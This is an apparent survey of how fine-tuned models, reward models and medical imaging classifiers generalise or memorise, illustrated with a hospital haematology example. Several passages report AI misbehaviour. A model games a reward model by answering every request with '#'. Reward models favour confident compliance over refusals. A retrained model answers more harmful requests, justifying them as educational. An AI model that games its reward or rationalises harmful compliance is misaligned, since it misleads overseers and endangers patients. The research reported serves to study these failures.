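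With eight passes, scores outside mathematics first fell and then rose above their starting levels. Accuracy on GPQA's science questions went from 41.8% to 28.3% after 20 training steps, and reached 63.3% after 640. Accuracy on programming problems went from 37.5% to 14.8% and then to 55.1%. The pattern held over three random seeds. Overly aggressive training, with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, lowered scores even in mathematics.

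Repetition can help when examples are few. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%.

Ren and colleagues also varied the solutions while keeping the questions the same. Training on short solutions written by people, some with missing steps, lowered the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Clean step-by-step solutions from the larger model raised it to 40.3%, and adding the model's exploratory reasoning raised it to 55.1%. The human solutions came from a public collection of mixed quality, so we can't conclude that careful expert solutions would also lower the score. But the result does suggest that a busy haematologist's one-line answers would be poor examples to imitate.

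Even training on worked solutions to a simple number game, similar to the card game, raised accuracy on 500 competition-style mathematics problems from 77.8% to 91.5%. The game contains little mathematics, so Ren and colleagues think the model learned procedures such as checking a result and going back to try another approach. The model may instead have had these procedures already, and the training only led it to use them.

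A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same mathematics data, and its GPQA score fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. On one problem, it repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of space. It had apparently learned to imitate careful reasoning but not to use it to solve problems.

The 14-billion-parameter model also fully answered more harmful requests after retraining, up from 20.0% to 53.7%, even though the training data were all mathematics. Without the exploratory reasoning, the share was 23.3%. The retrained model often justified answering in its reasoning, for example by calling the request educational.

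Ren and colleagues compared imitation with GRPO on the same questions and for the same number of updates. Imitation scored 63.3% on GPQA, and the better GRPO version scored 51.2%. The comparison was uneven because imitation had a larger model's solutions to learn from, while GRPO had only its own attempts. The two methods also used different amounts of compute.

### Matching the number of attempts

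Imitation usually trains on one answer per question, while reinforcement learning uses many attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked what happens if imitation gets as many answers. They used 17,391 mathematics questions, with eight attempts at each during reinforcement learning. On 12 tests of reasoning outside mathematics, this raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 33.8 to 43.8.

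They then trained the original model by imitation on data that matched reinforcement learning in different ways:

- **By questions.** With one correct solution to each question, where they could get one, the average was 38.7 if the solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 34.9 if they came from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.
- **By solvable questions.** Keeping only the roughly 10,000 questions that the model had solved during reinforcement learning gave somewhat better results from less data.
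- **By correct attempts.** With 39,623 correct solutions, imitation came close to reinforcement learning.
- **By all attempts.** Adding 98,641 attempts with wrong final answers, for a total of 138,264, brought the average to 43.7.

Mixing the sources raised the average slightly further, to 44.4, when 90% of the full-sized dataset came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues conclude that imitation can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence supports a tie. The lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and they trained each model only once and picked the best of several mixtures. On a second base model, the best mixture led by 0.1 points.

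Imitation did surprisingly well given that 71% of its examples ended in a wrong answer. Two language models rated the intermediate steps as mostly correct in 91% and 82% of these attempts, so the examples still contained useful mathematics. Replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct solutions made no clear difference.

The average score is a rough measure of generalisation. About 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from three of the 12 tests. One of these, MMLU-Pro, offers up to ten options per question. The model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1% on it, far below random guessing, probably because the scoring program could not parse its answers. Some of the improvement from better data may therefore come from better formatting.

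Three passes through the 39,623 correct solutions took nearly as much computing as one pass through the full dataset but gave a lower score, so extra computing does not explain the result. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition beats new problems. One possible explanation is that Hou and colleagues' full dataset already repeated each question about eight times, with a different attempt each time.

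### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped because they contained more ways of solving problems. A language model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. A few were very common and many were rare. The researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. The data with one attempt per question covered 101 methods, the data with eight covered 132, and the attempts made during reinforcement learning covered 137.

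Part of that increase comes simply from having more data. If a method's share of the data stays the same, a method that appears 13 times in the small dataset will appear about 104 times in one eight times as large, and so become covered.

A more direct test removed the rare methods, those in the bottom 20% by frequency, from the training data. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained without them used rare methods in 455 solutions, 40 of them correct. A model trained with them did so in 550 solutions, 108 of them correct. The rare examples did affect which methods the model used and how well it used them. But Hou and colleagues do not report how much overall accuracy fell without these examples, so it is unclear how much of the ten-point gain came from them.

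A theorem about a very small network suggests why reinforcement learning might need less help with rare methods. Each question has K correct answers, one for each method. Imitation learns an answer more strongly the more often it appears in the training data, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct answers equally and so learns them all. On new questions that only one method can solve, imitation succeeds if that method's share of the training data is at least 1/log K, but has at most a 50% chance if the share is below 1/K. For 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. No more than four methods can each have a 22% share, so the theorem does not explain how imitation could learn 132 methods. It also depends on each method's share of the data, which stays the same if the dataset grows without changing its mix of methods.

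### What experts can supply

The hospital can't replicate Hou and colleagues' method with experts judging the attempts. If a haematologist needed only one minute to judge each attempt, 138,264 attempts would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. In mathematics, a program can judge each attempt almost instantly by comparing the final answer with a known one.

Varying the instructions takes much less expert time. The hospital could state a different ferritin limit in each training prompt and let a program work out the diagnosis for every patient without complications. The haematologist would need to check only the patients with complications, such as infections.

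The hospital could also have a model write eight worked diagnoses for each of the 200 records and keep those that match the haematologist's label, which would give up to 1,600 without new labels. But matching the label is a weaker check on the reasoning than it is in mathematics. A wrong method rarely leads to the right number in a long calculation, but a model that always answered "iron deficiency" would be right for 60% of the patients, whatever reasoning it wrote. The haematologist would therefore have to read a sample of the reasoning.

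These solutions would also cover only the 200 patients' conditions and only methods the model already uses. If the model never considers infection when it interprets a ferritin result, the haematologist will have to demonstrate how.

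## What do models of human preference memorise?

Reward models score answers in place of a person. The first study of memorisation in these models found that they memorise clear-cut preferences, traces of how researchers collected the data, and exceptions to crude rules such as "longer is better". On new answers, they rely on the crude rules.

### Training on pairs

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores to calculate p, the predicted probability of the person's choice. Training minimises the error −ln p, averaged over all pairs.

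Suppose the haematologist prefers a report that names the next test over one that doesn't, and the reward model scores the preferred report 1 point higher. Then p is 73% and the error is 0.31. If the haematologist had preferred the other report, p would be 27% and the error 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order.

The error never reaches zero, even when the model ranks the two reports correctly. Widening the preferred report's lead from 1 point to 4 cuts the error from 0.31 to 0.02. A reward model can therefore lower its training error just by becoming more confident about pairs it already ranks correctly.

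### Why optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model's mistakes matter more once another model is optimised against it, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes 16 reports and the hospital keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that each score is the report's true quality plus an unrelated error, that quality and error are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the errors average zero over all reports. On average, the chosen report will be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical one, but its score will also be 1.25 standard deviations too high. With 1,000 reports, the score will be 2.3 standard deviations too high.

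Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the model until the model writes reports unlike any the haematologist compared. If the labelled reports ran from 100 to 300 words and the haematologist usually preferred the longer of the two, no label shows that 3,000 words is too many. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's output moves away from the starting model's.

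In *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with a weak version of this penalty learned to answer every request with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python code. In one part of the reward model's training data, 40% to 50% of the lines were comments and every example had a positive label. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores.

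A good test score doesn't rule out such failures. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models and compares their scores with how useful they are in practice. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results when each model was used to pick the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, reward models with low scores gave poor results, but those with decent and good scores gave similar results to each other. Some high scorers gave much worse results because their base model or training prompts differed from those of the model being trained.

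### Leaving people out

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured counterfactual memorisation, the gain from having an example in the training data, on two datasets of human preferences. PRISM contains about 57,900 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who talked to language models from a pool of 21 and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The study's subset of the Community Alignment dataset has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. One language model wrote all the answers in it, and people only picked the best of four.

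Verhoeven and colleagues left out all of a person's pairs together, because leaving out one pair at a time would have kept that person's other choices in the training data. For each dataset, they trained 25 versions of a billion-parameter reward model. Each person's pairs were in the training data of 20 versions and absent from the other five.

They then plotted every pair on a map. A pair's horizontal position is the average probability that models trained on it gave to the person's actual choice, and its vertical position is the same average for models not trained on it. A pair at 0.9 and 0.3 has a memorisation score of 0.6 and lies towards the bottom right. Few pairs were strongly memorised, and most were in the top right corner, where the models predict the choice whether or not they trained on the pair.

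To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it refused the request. They combined these with what the datasets recorded about the people and the source models, and used a small network to predict each pair's position on the map. The network explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation scores for PRISM and about a third for Community Alignment.

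### Clear preferences

One of the best predictors of memorisation was how strongly the person preferred the chosen answer. In PRISM, one person might rate two answers 95 and 20, while another rates them 51 and 50. Models trained on a pair predicted the choice more confidently when the margin between the ratings was larger. For models trained without the pair, the margin made little difference except at the extremes.

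Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. They argue that an ideal reward model would predict obvious choices from general rules and reserve memorisation for subtle or controversial ones. Instead, the models seem to have lowered their training error by widening the score gap on pairs where the choice was obvious.

Part of this result may come from the training method. The training objective for PRISM included the users' margins, a technique from Meta's Llama 2. Meta had reported that it helps with answers that are easy to tell apart and hurts with similar ones. The objective for Community Alignment did not include margins, and margin was still the strongest predictor. However, people in that dataset gave no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate margins from prompts that several people had answered.

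It is also debatable whether memorising clear preferences is a mistake. In Feldman's theory, memorising a label is more useful when the label is reliable, and a choice between scores of 95 and 20 is more reliable than one between 51 and 50. The more worrying result is that the models were hardly better at predicting clear human preferences than weak ones when they had not trained on them.

### Traces of data collection

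In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models' input didn't include this information, but they could infer it from the writing style. They ranked the 21 source models much as the users did. When a usually popular model's answer lost, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it, so they had to memorise such exceptions.

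Recognising a good writer's style is of some use, because some models write better answers than others, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. It could also mislead the hospital when a new language model writes in the style of a popular one but is less accurate.

Community Alignment has only one source model, so this clue was not available. There, information about the users was the second most important predictor of memorisation, mainly because the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models had memorised a trace of that round. Because education and recruitment round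 overlap almost completely, the data can't show which of them matters.

### Longer and more obliging answers

Length and complexity influenced the models' predictions about twice as much for unseen pairs as for pairs they had trained on. When the person had chosen the longer answer, the models usually predicted this without training on the pair, but they often had to memorise pairs where the person had chosen the shorter one. In a separate analysis of PRISM, in which a network found its own features, the most strongly memorised pairs also tended to have brief preferred answers, sometimes of a single word.

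The models also readily predicted that people would prefer an answer that did what they asked, but had to memorise the cases where people preferred a refusal. This could be dangerous in medicine. A haematologist may prefer "I can't tell without a ferritin result" to a confident diagnosis, but a reward model that has learned to favour compliance would score the diagnosis higher, and reinforcement learning would then train the hospital's model to guess.

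A preference model that memorises each short winning answer no longer makes the training errors that could have corrected its reliance on length. The same thing happens in Bayat and colleagues' example when a model memorises the cows on sand.

### How far the results reach

Each pair was absent from only five training runs, so the scores of single pairs are noisy, and the results for groups of pairs are more reliable. The analysis also finds only associations. To show that length itself drives the scores, researchers would have to change an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

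Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained the models for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one. By the third pass, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorisation. But the team trained only about 2% of the parameters, which usually leads to less memorisation than training all of them.

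A model with three billion parameters gave very similar results, with slightly more memorisation. That model is still small, and the paper draws no conclusions about models above ten billion. The participants were ordinary users talking about whatever they liked. Specialists may judge length and refusals differently, but a hospital would have hundreds of pairs instead of tens of thousands. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorised each example more strongly when there were fewer of them.

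### Familiar and unfamiliar preferences

A hospital with few expert labels could train a small reward model on them, use it to label thousands more pairs, and train a larger model on those new labels. If the larger model outperforms the smaller one, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the improvement carries over to other preference datasets. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, training on one at a time and testing on all three of the same kind.

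The table shows accuracy for Llama models tested on the helpfulness datasets. The small model has one billion parameters and the large one eight billion. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and training labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
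| Large model, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, original labels from the dataset in each column | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The large model did better than its teacher on familiar preferences but was close to chance on Anthropic Helpful. The longer answer is preferred in 59% of that dataset's pairs, so always picking it would have beaten both models. On RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, the same rule would be right only 34% of the time.

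Training on a different dataset hurt performance on unfamiliar preferences more than weak labels did. Le and colleagues compared each large model with one trained directly on the original labels of the test dataset. Averaged over all their experiments, models trained on weak labels were 1.0 point behind on familiar preferences and 6.4 points behind on unfamiliar ones. Of those 6.4 points, 5.2 remained when the model learned from the original labels of its own dataset. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and standards of judgement, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because the people who labelled the datasets wanted different things.

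The remedy that Le and colleagues propose is anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the reward model for representing answers differently from the copy:

total error = preference error + λ × average squared difference between the two models' internal representations

Anchoring reduced the average gap on unfamiliar preferences from 6.4 points to 5.5, removing most of the loss from weak labels. It added about 14% to training time in a typical run. Stopping early, or limiting how many parameters could change, helped less in the setting shown in the table. But anchoring did not always work. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its small teacher's 59.4%. The weakest of the three penalties that Le and colleagues tried gave the best results, so an even weaker one might do better.

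### What a harder benchmark shows

Verhoeven and colleagues also cite RewardBench 2 as evidence that reward models do much worse on prompts unlike those in their training data. Leading models scored 20 points or more lower on it than on the original RewardBench. But Malik and colleagues, who created RewardBench 2, removed prompts that overlapped with 20 common tests of language models and did not compare their prompts with the reward models' training data.

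The format had also changed, from choosing the better of two answers in the original test to choosing the best of four in most of the new one. A model that prefers the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. The change in format could still explain much of the drop without any memorisation, and the new questions were also meant to be harder.

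There is better evidence that the original test rewarded familiarity with a particular source. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4's judgements determined which answers counted as correct for some of the test's hard questions. This favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, whether or not people would have shared those preferences.

Adding more labels of the same kind does not reliably solve the problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* that increasing the training data from 40,000 pairs to 400,000 raised an ordinary reward model's average score on the original RewardBench only from 64.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy improved on safety and difficult conversations but fell from 64.8% to 57.9% on reasoning.

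### Do the preference data resurface?

Preference data can contain private information, such as details of the hospital's patients. If the reward model memorises these details, reinforcement learning might pass them on to the final model. Pappu and colleagues tested this with about 3,500 invented pieces of Python code. They counted a piece as memorised if the final model reproduced its continuation almost exactly but a model that had not trained on the piece did not.

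A model fine-tuned directly on the code memorised 17.6% of the pieces. When the code was used instead to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, the final model memorised 0.9%. For another set of examples, which contained invented file paths with people's names, the rates were 50% and zero. A reward is a single number for a whole answer, so the model would have to produce a private detail by chance before the reward could reinforce it.

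However, reinforcement learning did not erase everything a model had already memorised. Of 319 pieces that one model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% were still memorised after reinforcement learning. A hospital should therefore worry more about patients' details in the example reports it uses for fine-tuning than in the pairs it uses to train the reward model.

These tests detect only copied text. The model that wrote nothing but "#" had apparently picked up a bias from the reward model's training data without copying an example. The hospital's model could pick up a preference for long or compliant reports in the same way, and these tests would not detect it.

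Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preferences. With one such method, Pappu and colleagues found that 18% to 20% of the code pieces resurfaced, though they used different language models for this experiment. Direct training still defines a reward implicitly, as a multiple of ln(p(trained) / p(starting)), where p is the probability each model gives the answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this reward depends more on exact wording than a separate reward model's does. Raising the reward for "iron deficiency anaemia" may leave the reward for "sideropenic anaemia" unchanged, or even lower it. In their experiments, implicit rewards were usually less accurate than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but as accurate or more so when the subject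 changed to mathematics or code.

### Holding out raters and source models

Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on groups of users or source models that were absent from training. Suppose three haematologists have judged 600 pairs of reports from four language models, with 50 pairs for each combination of haematologist and language model. Both reports in a pair come from the same language model, so the reward model can't predict the choice by recognising the writer. The hospital could hold out one haematologist and one language model:

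| | Reports from three familiar models | Reports from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Two familiar haematologists | 250 pairs for training, 50 for an ordinary test | 100 pairs for testing |
| New haematologist | 150 pairs for testing | 50 pairs for testing |

A lower score with the new haematologist would suggest that the reward model has learned the personal tastes of the other two, or that the new one has unusual standards. A lower score on the new language model's reports would suggest that the reward model relies on the style of reports from familiar models. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the hospital should repeat the exercise, holding out each combination of haematologist and language model in turn. That takes 12 training runs and tests the reward model on all 600 pairs under the hardest condition, but the results still come from only three haematologists.

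The hospital can check whether the reward model relies on length, without new labels, by measuring its accuracy separately on the pairs in which the haematologist chose the shorter report. If the preferred report is the longer one in 60% of pairs, a model that has learned only to prefer longer reports will score 60% overall and zero on the pairs in which the haematologist chose the shorter one. The same check works for pairs in which the haematologist preferred a report that declined to give a diagnosis.

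## Why do labels concentrated on common cases give brittle systems?

If experts label cases in proportion to how often they occur, most rare types get no labels, and a test drawn from the same cases contains too few rare ones to reveal the problem. The system then scores well, and the problem goes unnoticed until rare cases become more frequent or a mistake on one of them does serious harm.

### Ten common types and a hundred rare ones

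Suppose the hospital extends its model to all blood disorders and sorts the cases into 110 types. Ten common types make up 90% of patients, at 9% each, and 100 rare types make up the other 10%, at 0.1% each. The haematologist labels 200 patients as they arrive.

Each common type gets about 18 labels. A given rare type gets none with a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so only about 18 of the 100 rare types get any label. Suppose also that the model is right 98% of the time on types with at least one label, which is generous for a single label, and 30% of the time on the others. Then:

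accuracy on rare cases = 0.18 × 98% + 0.82 × 30% ≈ 42%

overall accuracy = 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 42% ≈ 92%

About three-quarters of the model's mistakes are on rare cases, which make up a tenth of the patients. If neighbouring clinics start sending their puzzling patients to the hospital and rare cases rise to 40% of the total, overall accuracy drops to about 76%, even though the model hasn't changed.

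Collecting more labels with the same mix of cases helps slowly. With 400 labels, about 33 of the 100 rare types have at least one label, and overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. Covering 90 of the rare types would take about 2,300 labels, about 2,070 of which would go to the ten common types.

How brittle the system is depends heavily on how well pretraining makes up for missing labels. If pretraining let the model diagnose unlabelled types correctly 80% of the time, the same change in patients would lower overall accuracy only from about 97% to 92%.

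Real data show a similar pattern, though rarity is only part of the explanation. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that were hard to see. It detected 95.7% of an even rarer kind, but with only 29 cases, that is not clearly below average. They call the general problem hidden stratification. One label, such as "fracture", covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the overall score hides failures on some of them.

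### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Even when rare cases have labels, a model can learn a shortcut that works for the common ones. The best-studied example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Hospital archives contain many X-rays of patients who already have a drain, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

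A radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team reviewed the errors of a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team measured the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without.

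In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected how the model did on treated patients. It did worst on untreated patients, who most need a warning because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight pretrained image models, six of them trained on medical images. They kept each model's parameters fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output, using 4,758 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The overall AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

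They then looked at the smallest quarter of the collapses. The classifiers detected 84% to 97% of these in patients with a tube and 44% to 58% in patients without one. Fine-tuning the whole model raised the best result for patients without a tube to 72%, but six of the eight models still detected at most half of these cases. The paper's text calls these figures detection rates, while a table caption calls them AUCs. They are more likely to be detection rates, because they match simple fractions such as 14/29 and 18/25, and each of the five test sets contained about 28 such patients.

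The shortcut is attractive because it usually works. In this dataset, 74% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 11% of the others. A rule based only on the tube would be right on 81% of the X-rays but would miss every collapsed lung in a patient without one.

The tube is a likelier reason for the difference in detection than X-rays without tubes being harder to read. When models had to outline small collapses, the one that did best on untreated patients had an overlap score of 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one, where 1 is perfect, so the untreated collapses were no harder to locate.

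The size of the effect varies between models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on X-rays with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset.

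But Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found only a small gap in one of the other five. They trained a classifier on MedCLIP's output and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. For patients without a collapsed lung, the drain labels came from another model, and three of the five X-rays the team inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none. The true gap in this experiment is therefore uncertain.

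### Accuracy on the worst group

A developer who knows which groups of cases exist can report accuracy on the worst-performing group as well as average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports both for three datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. In the first, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In the second, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In the third, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

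The table compares ordinary training with a method that stops training early and concentrates on whichever group has the highest training error.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group method: average | Worst-group method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
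| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The ordinary models got at least 99.9% of the training cases right even in their worst group. They had memorised many of the exceptions without learning a rule that covered new ones, as in Bayat and colleagues' example of cows on sand.

The worst-group method minimises the largest of the groups' average errors:

minimise, over the model's parameters, max over groups g of (average error in g)

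Training to reduce the worst group's error achieves little if the model can memorise all its training data, because every group's training error is then close to zero. In hair-colour classification, this method left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% until Sagawa and colleagues also limited how closely the model could fit its training data.

Limiting the fit by early stopping, without the worst-group method, reduced accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 6.7% for birds and from 41.1% to 25.0% for hair colour, because fitting the common groups made the models less accurate on the rare ones. Memorising the exceptions had helped a little, as one would expect from Feldman's theorem.

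The worst-group method lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points compared with ordinary training. It also requires someone to record the group of every training case. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that in medical imaging this information is often incomplete or missing.

### The nineteenth label for a common type

Additional labels for the same type of case help less and less. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with birds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. They approximate this kind of gap as C/√n, where n is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. Under this approximation, halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

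Suppose the hospital's 2% error on common types follows the same rule. The nineteenth label for a common type then lowers its error by about 0.05 percentage points. The type makes up 9% of patients, so overall accuracy rises by about 0.005 points. The first label for a rare type raises accuracy on that type from 30% to 98%, which raises overall accuracy by 0.068 points, about 14 times as much, although the rare type has only one-ninetieth as many patients.

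If the haematologist keeps labelling patients as they arrive, only about one label in 12 will go to a type that doesn't have one yet. The formula is a rule of thumb that treats every label within a type as equally informative, but labels on near copies would add even less.

### Why the test looks fine

A test with the same mix of cases as the training data hides the weakness. If the hospital tests its model on another 200 patients as they arrive, about 20 will have a rare type. Accuracy measured on these 20 has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a true accuracy of 42% could easily be measured as 25% or 60%. About 67 of the 100 rare types will appear in neither the training data nor the test.

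The overall score can even favour the more brittle of two models. Compare the hospital's model with a steadier one that gets 94% of common cases and 70% of rare cases right:

| Model | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall, 10% rare | Overall, 40% rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's model | 98% | 42% | 92.4% | 76% |
| Steadier model | 94% | 70% | 91.6% | 84% |

With 200 test cases, each overall score has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the test can't distinguish the two models. If one did score clearly higher, it would more often be the hospital's.

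Scores that give positive and negative cases equal weight are harder to inflate. Only 0.4% of the X-rays in one of Pedersen and colleagues' test sets showed a collapsed lung, so a model that always answered "no" would be 99.6% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative ones, would be 50%. In *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment*, language models that can read images also had a balanced accuracy of 50% on findings related to collapsed lungs, while experienced intensive-care doctors reached 77% on good-quality X-rays. The comparison is tentative because few patients had such findings.

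Balanced accuracy still doesn't distinguish treated patients from untreated ones. That requires knowing who had a drain, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that an audit based on recorded categories misses any unrecorded group. The chest X-ray collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used has no drain labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes one workaround, which was to train a separate drain detector and use its predictions as labels.

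Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding hidden groups:

- **Labelling subtypes in advance.** A specialist lists the subtypes that matter and labels them in the test set. This takes a lot of time and misses any subtype that the specialist didn't think of.
- **Reviewing errors.** A specialist looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the team found the drains. Very rare types may produce too few mistakes to form a pattern.
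- **Clustering.** A program groups the test cases by the model's internal representation, and a specialist examines the groups with many errors. In the collapsed-lung data, 17% of X-rays in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group. The method did not usefully separate the subtypes in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

Once the hospital knows the feature, it can build a test in which the shortcut fails. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training data in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, then tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain. A rule based only on the drain would score 50%.

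### When a model's own mistakes create rare cases

In a task with several steps, a model's own decisions can create unfamiliar cases. Suppose the hospital trains a model to manage treatment over many visits by imitating the haematologist's decisions. The records only show patients whose earlier treatment the haematologist also chose. If the model prescribes too little iron at one visit, the patient may return in a condition that isn't in the records, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

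Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a model chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, the task has T steps, and a step costs at most 1. The expected extra cost can then be as high as about T²ε. The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows:

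ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ εT²/2

With an error rate of 1% and 20 visits, a model that recovered immediately from each mistake would make 0.2 mistakes on average, and one that never recovered would make about 2. With 40 visits, the figures are 0.4 and about 7. Both models would score 99% on a held-out test of the haematologist's own records, because those records contain no situations that follow from a model's mistake.

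Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model perform the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add these labels to the earlier data and train a new model on everything.
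5. Repeat, then keep the version that does best in validation.

The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can quickly repair any mistake, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong dose can do permanent harm, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

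Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a person demonstrating how to steer. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more demonstration laps. The laps were all much alike, so they contained little information about how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15. In a version of Super Mario, the imitating model often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from further away, so it never demonstrated how to get unstuck.

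Mistakes do not always compound this badly. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that ordinary imitation can also keep the cost proportional to T when the model is trained to minimise −log p, the usual error in supervised fine-tuning. Under their assumptions, the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a task depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length. A departure adds at most T to the cost, so the expected cost grows only in proportion to T.

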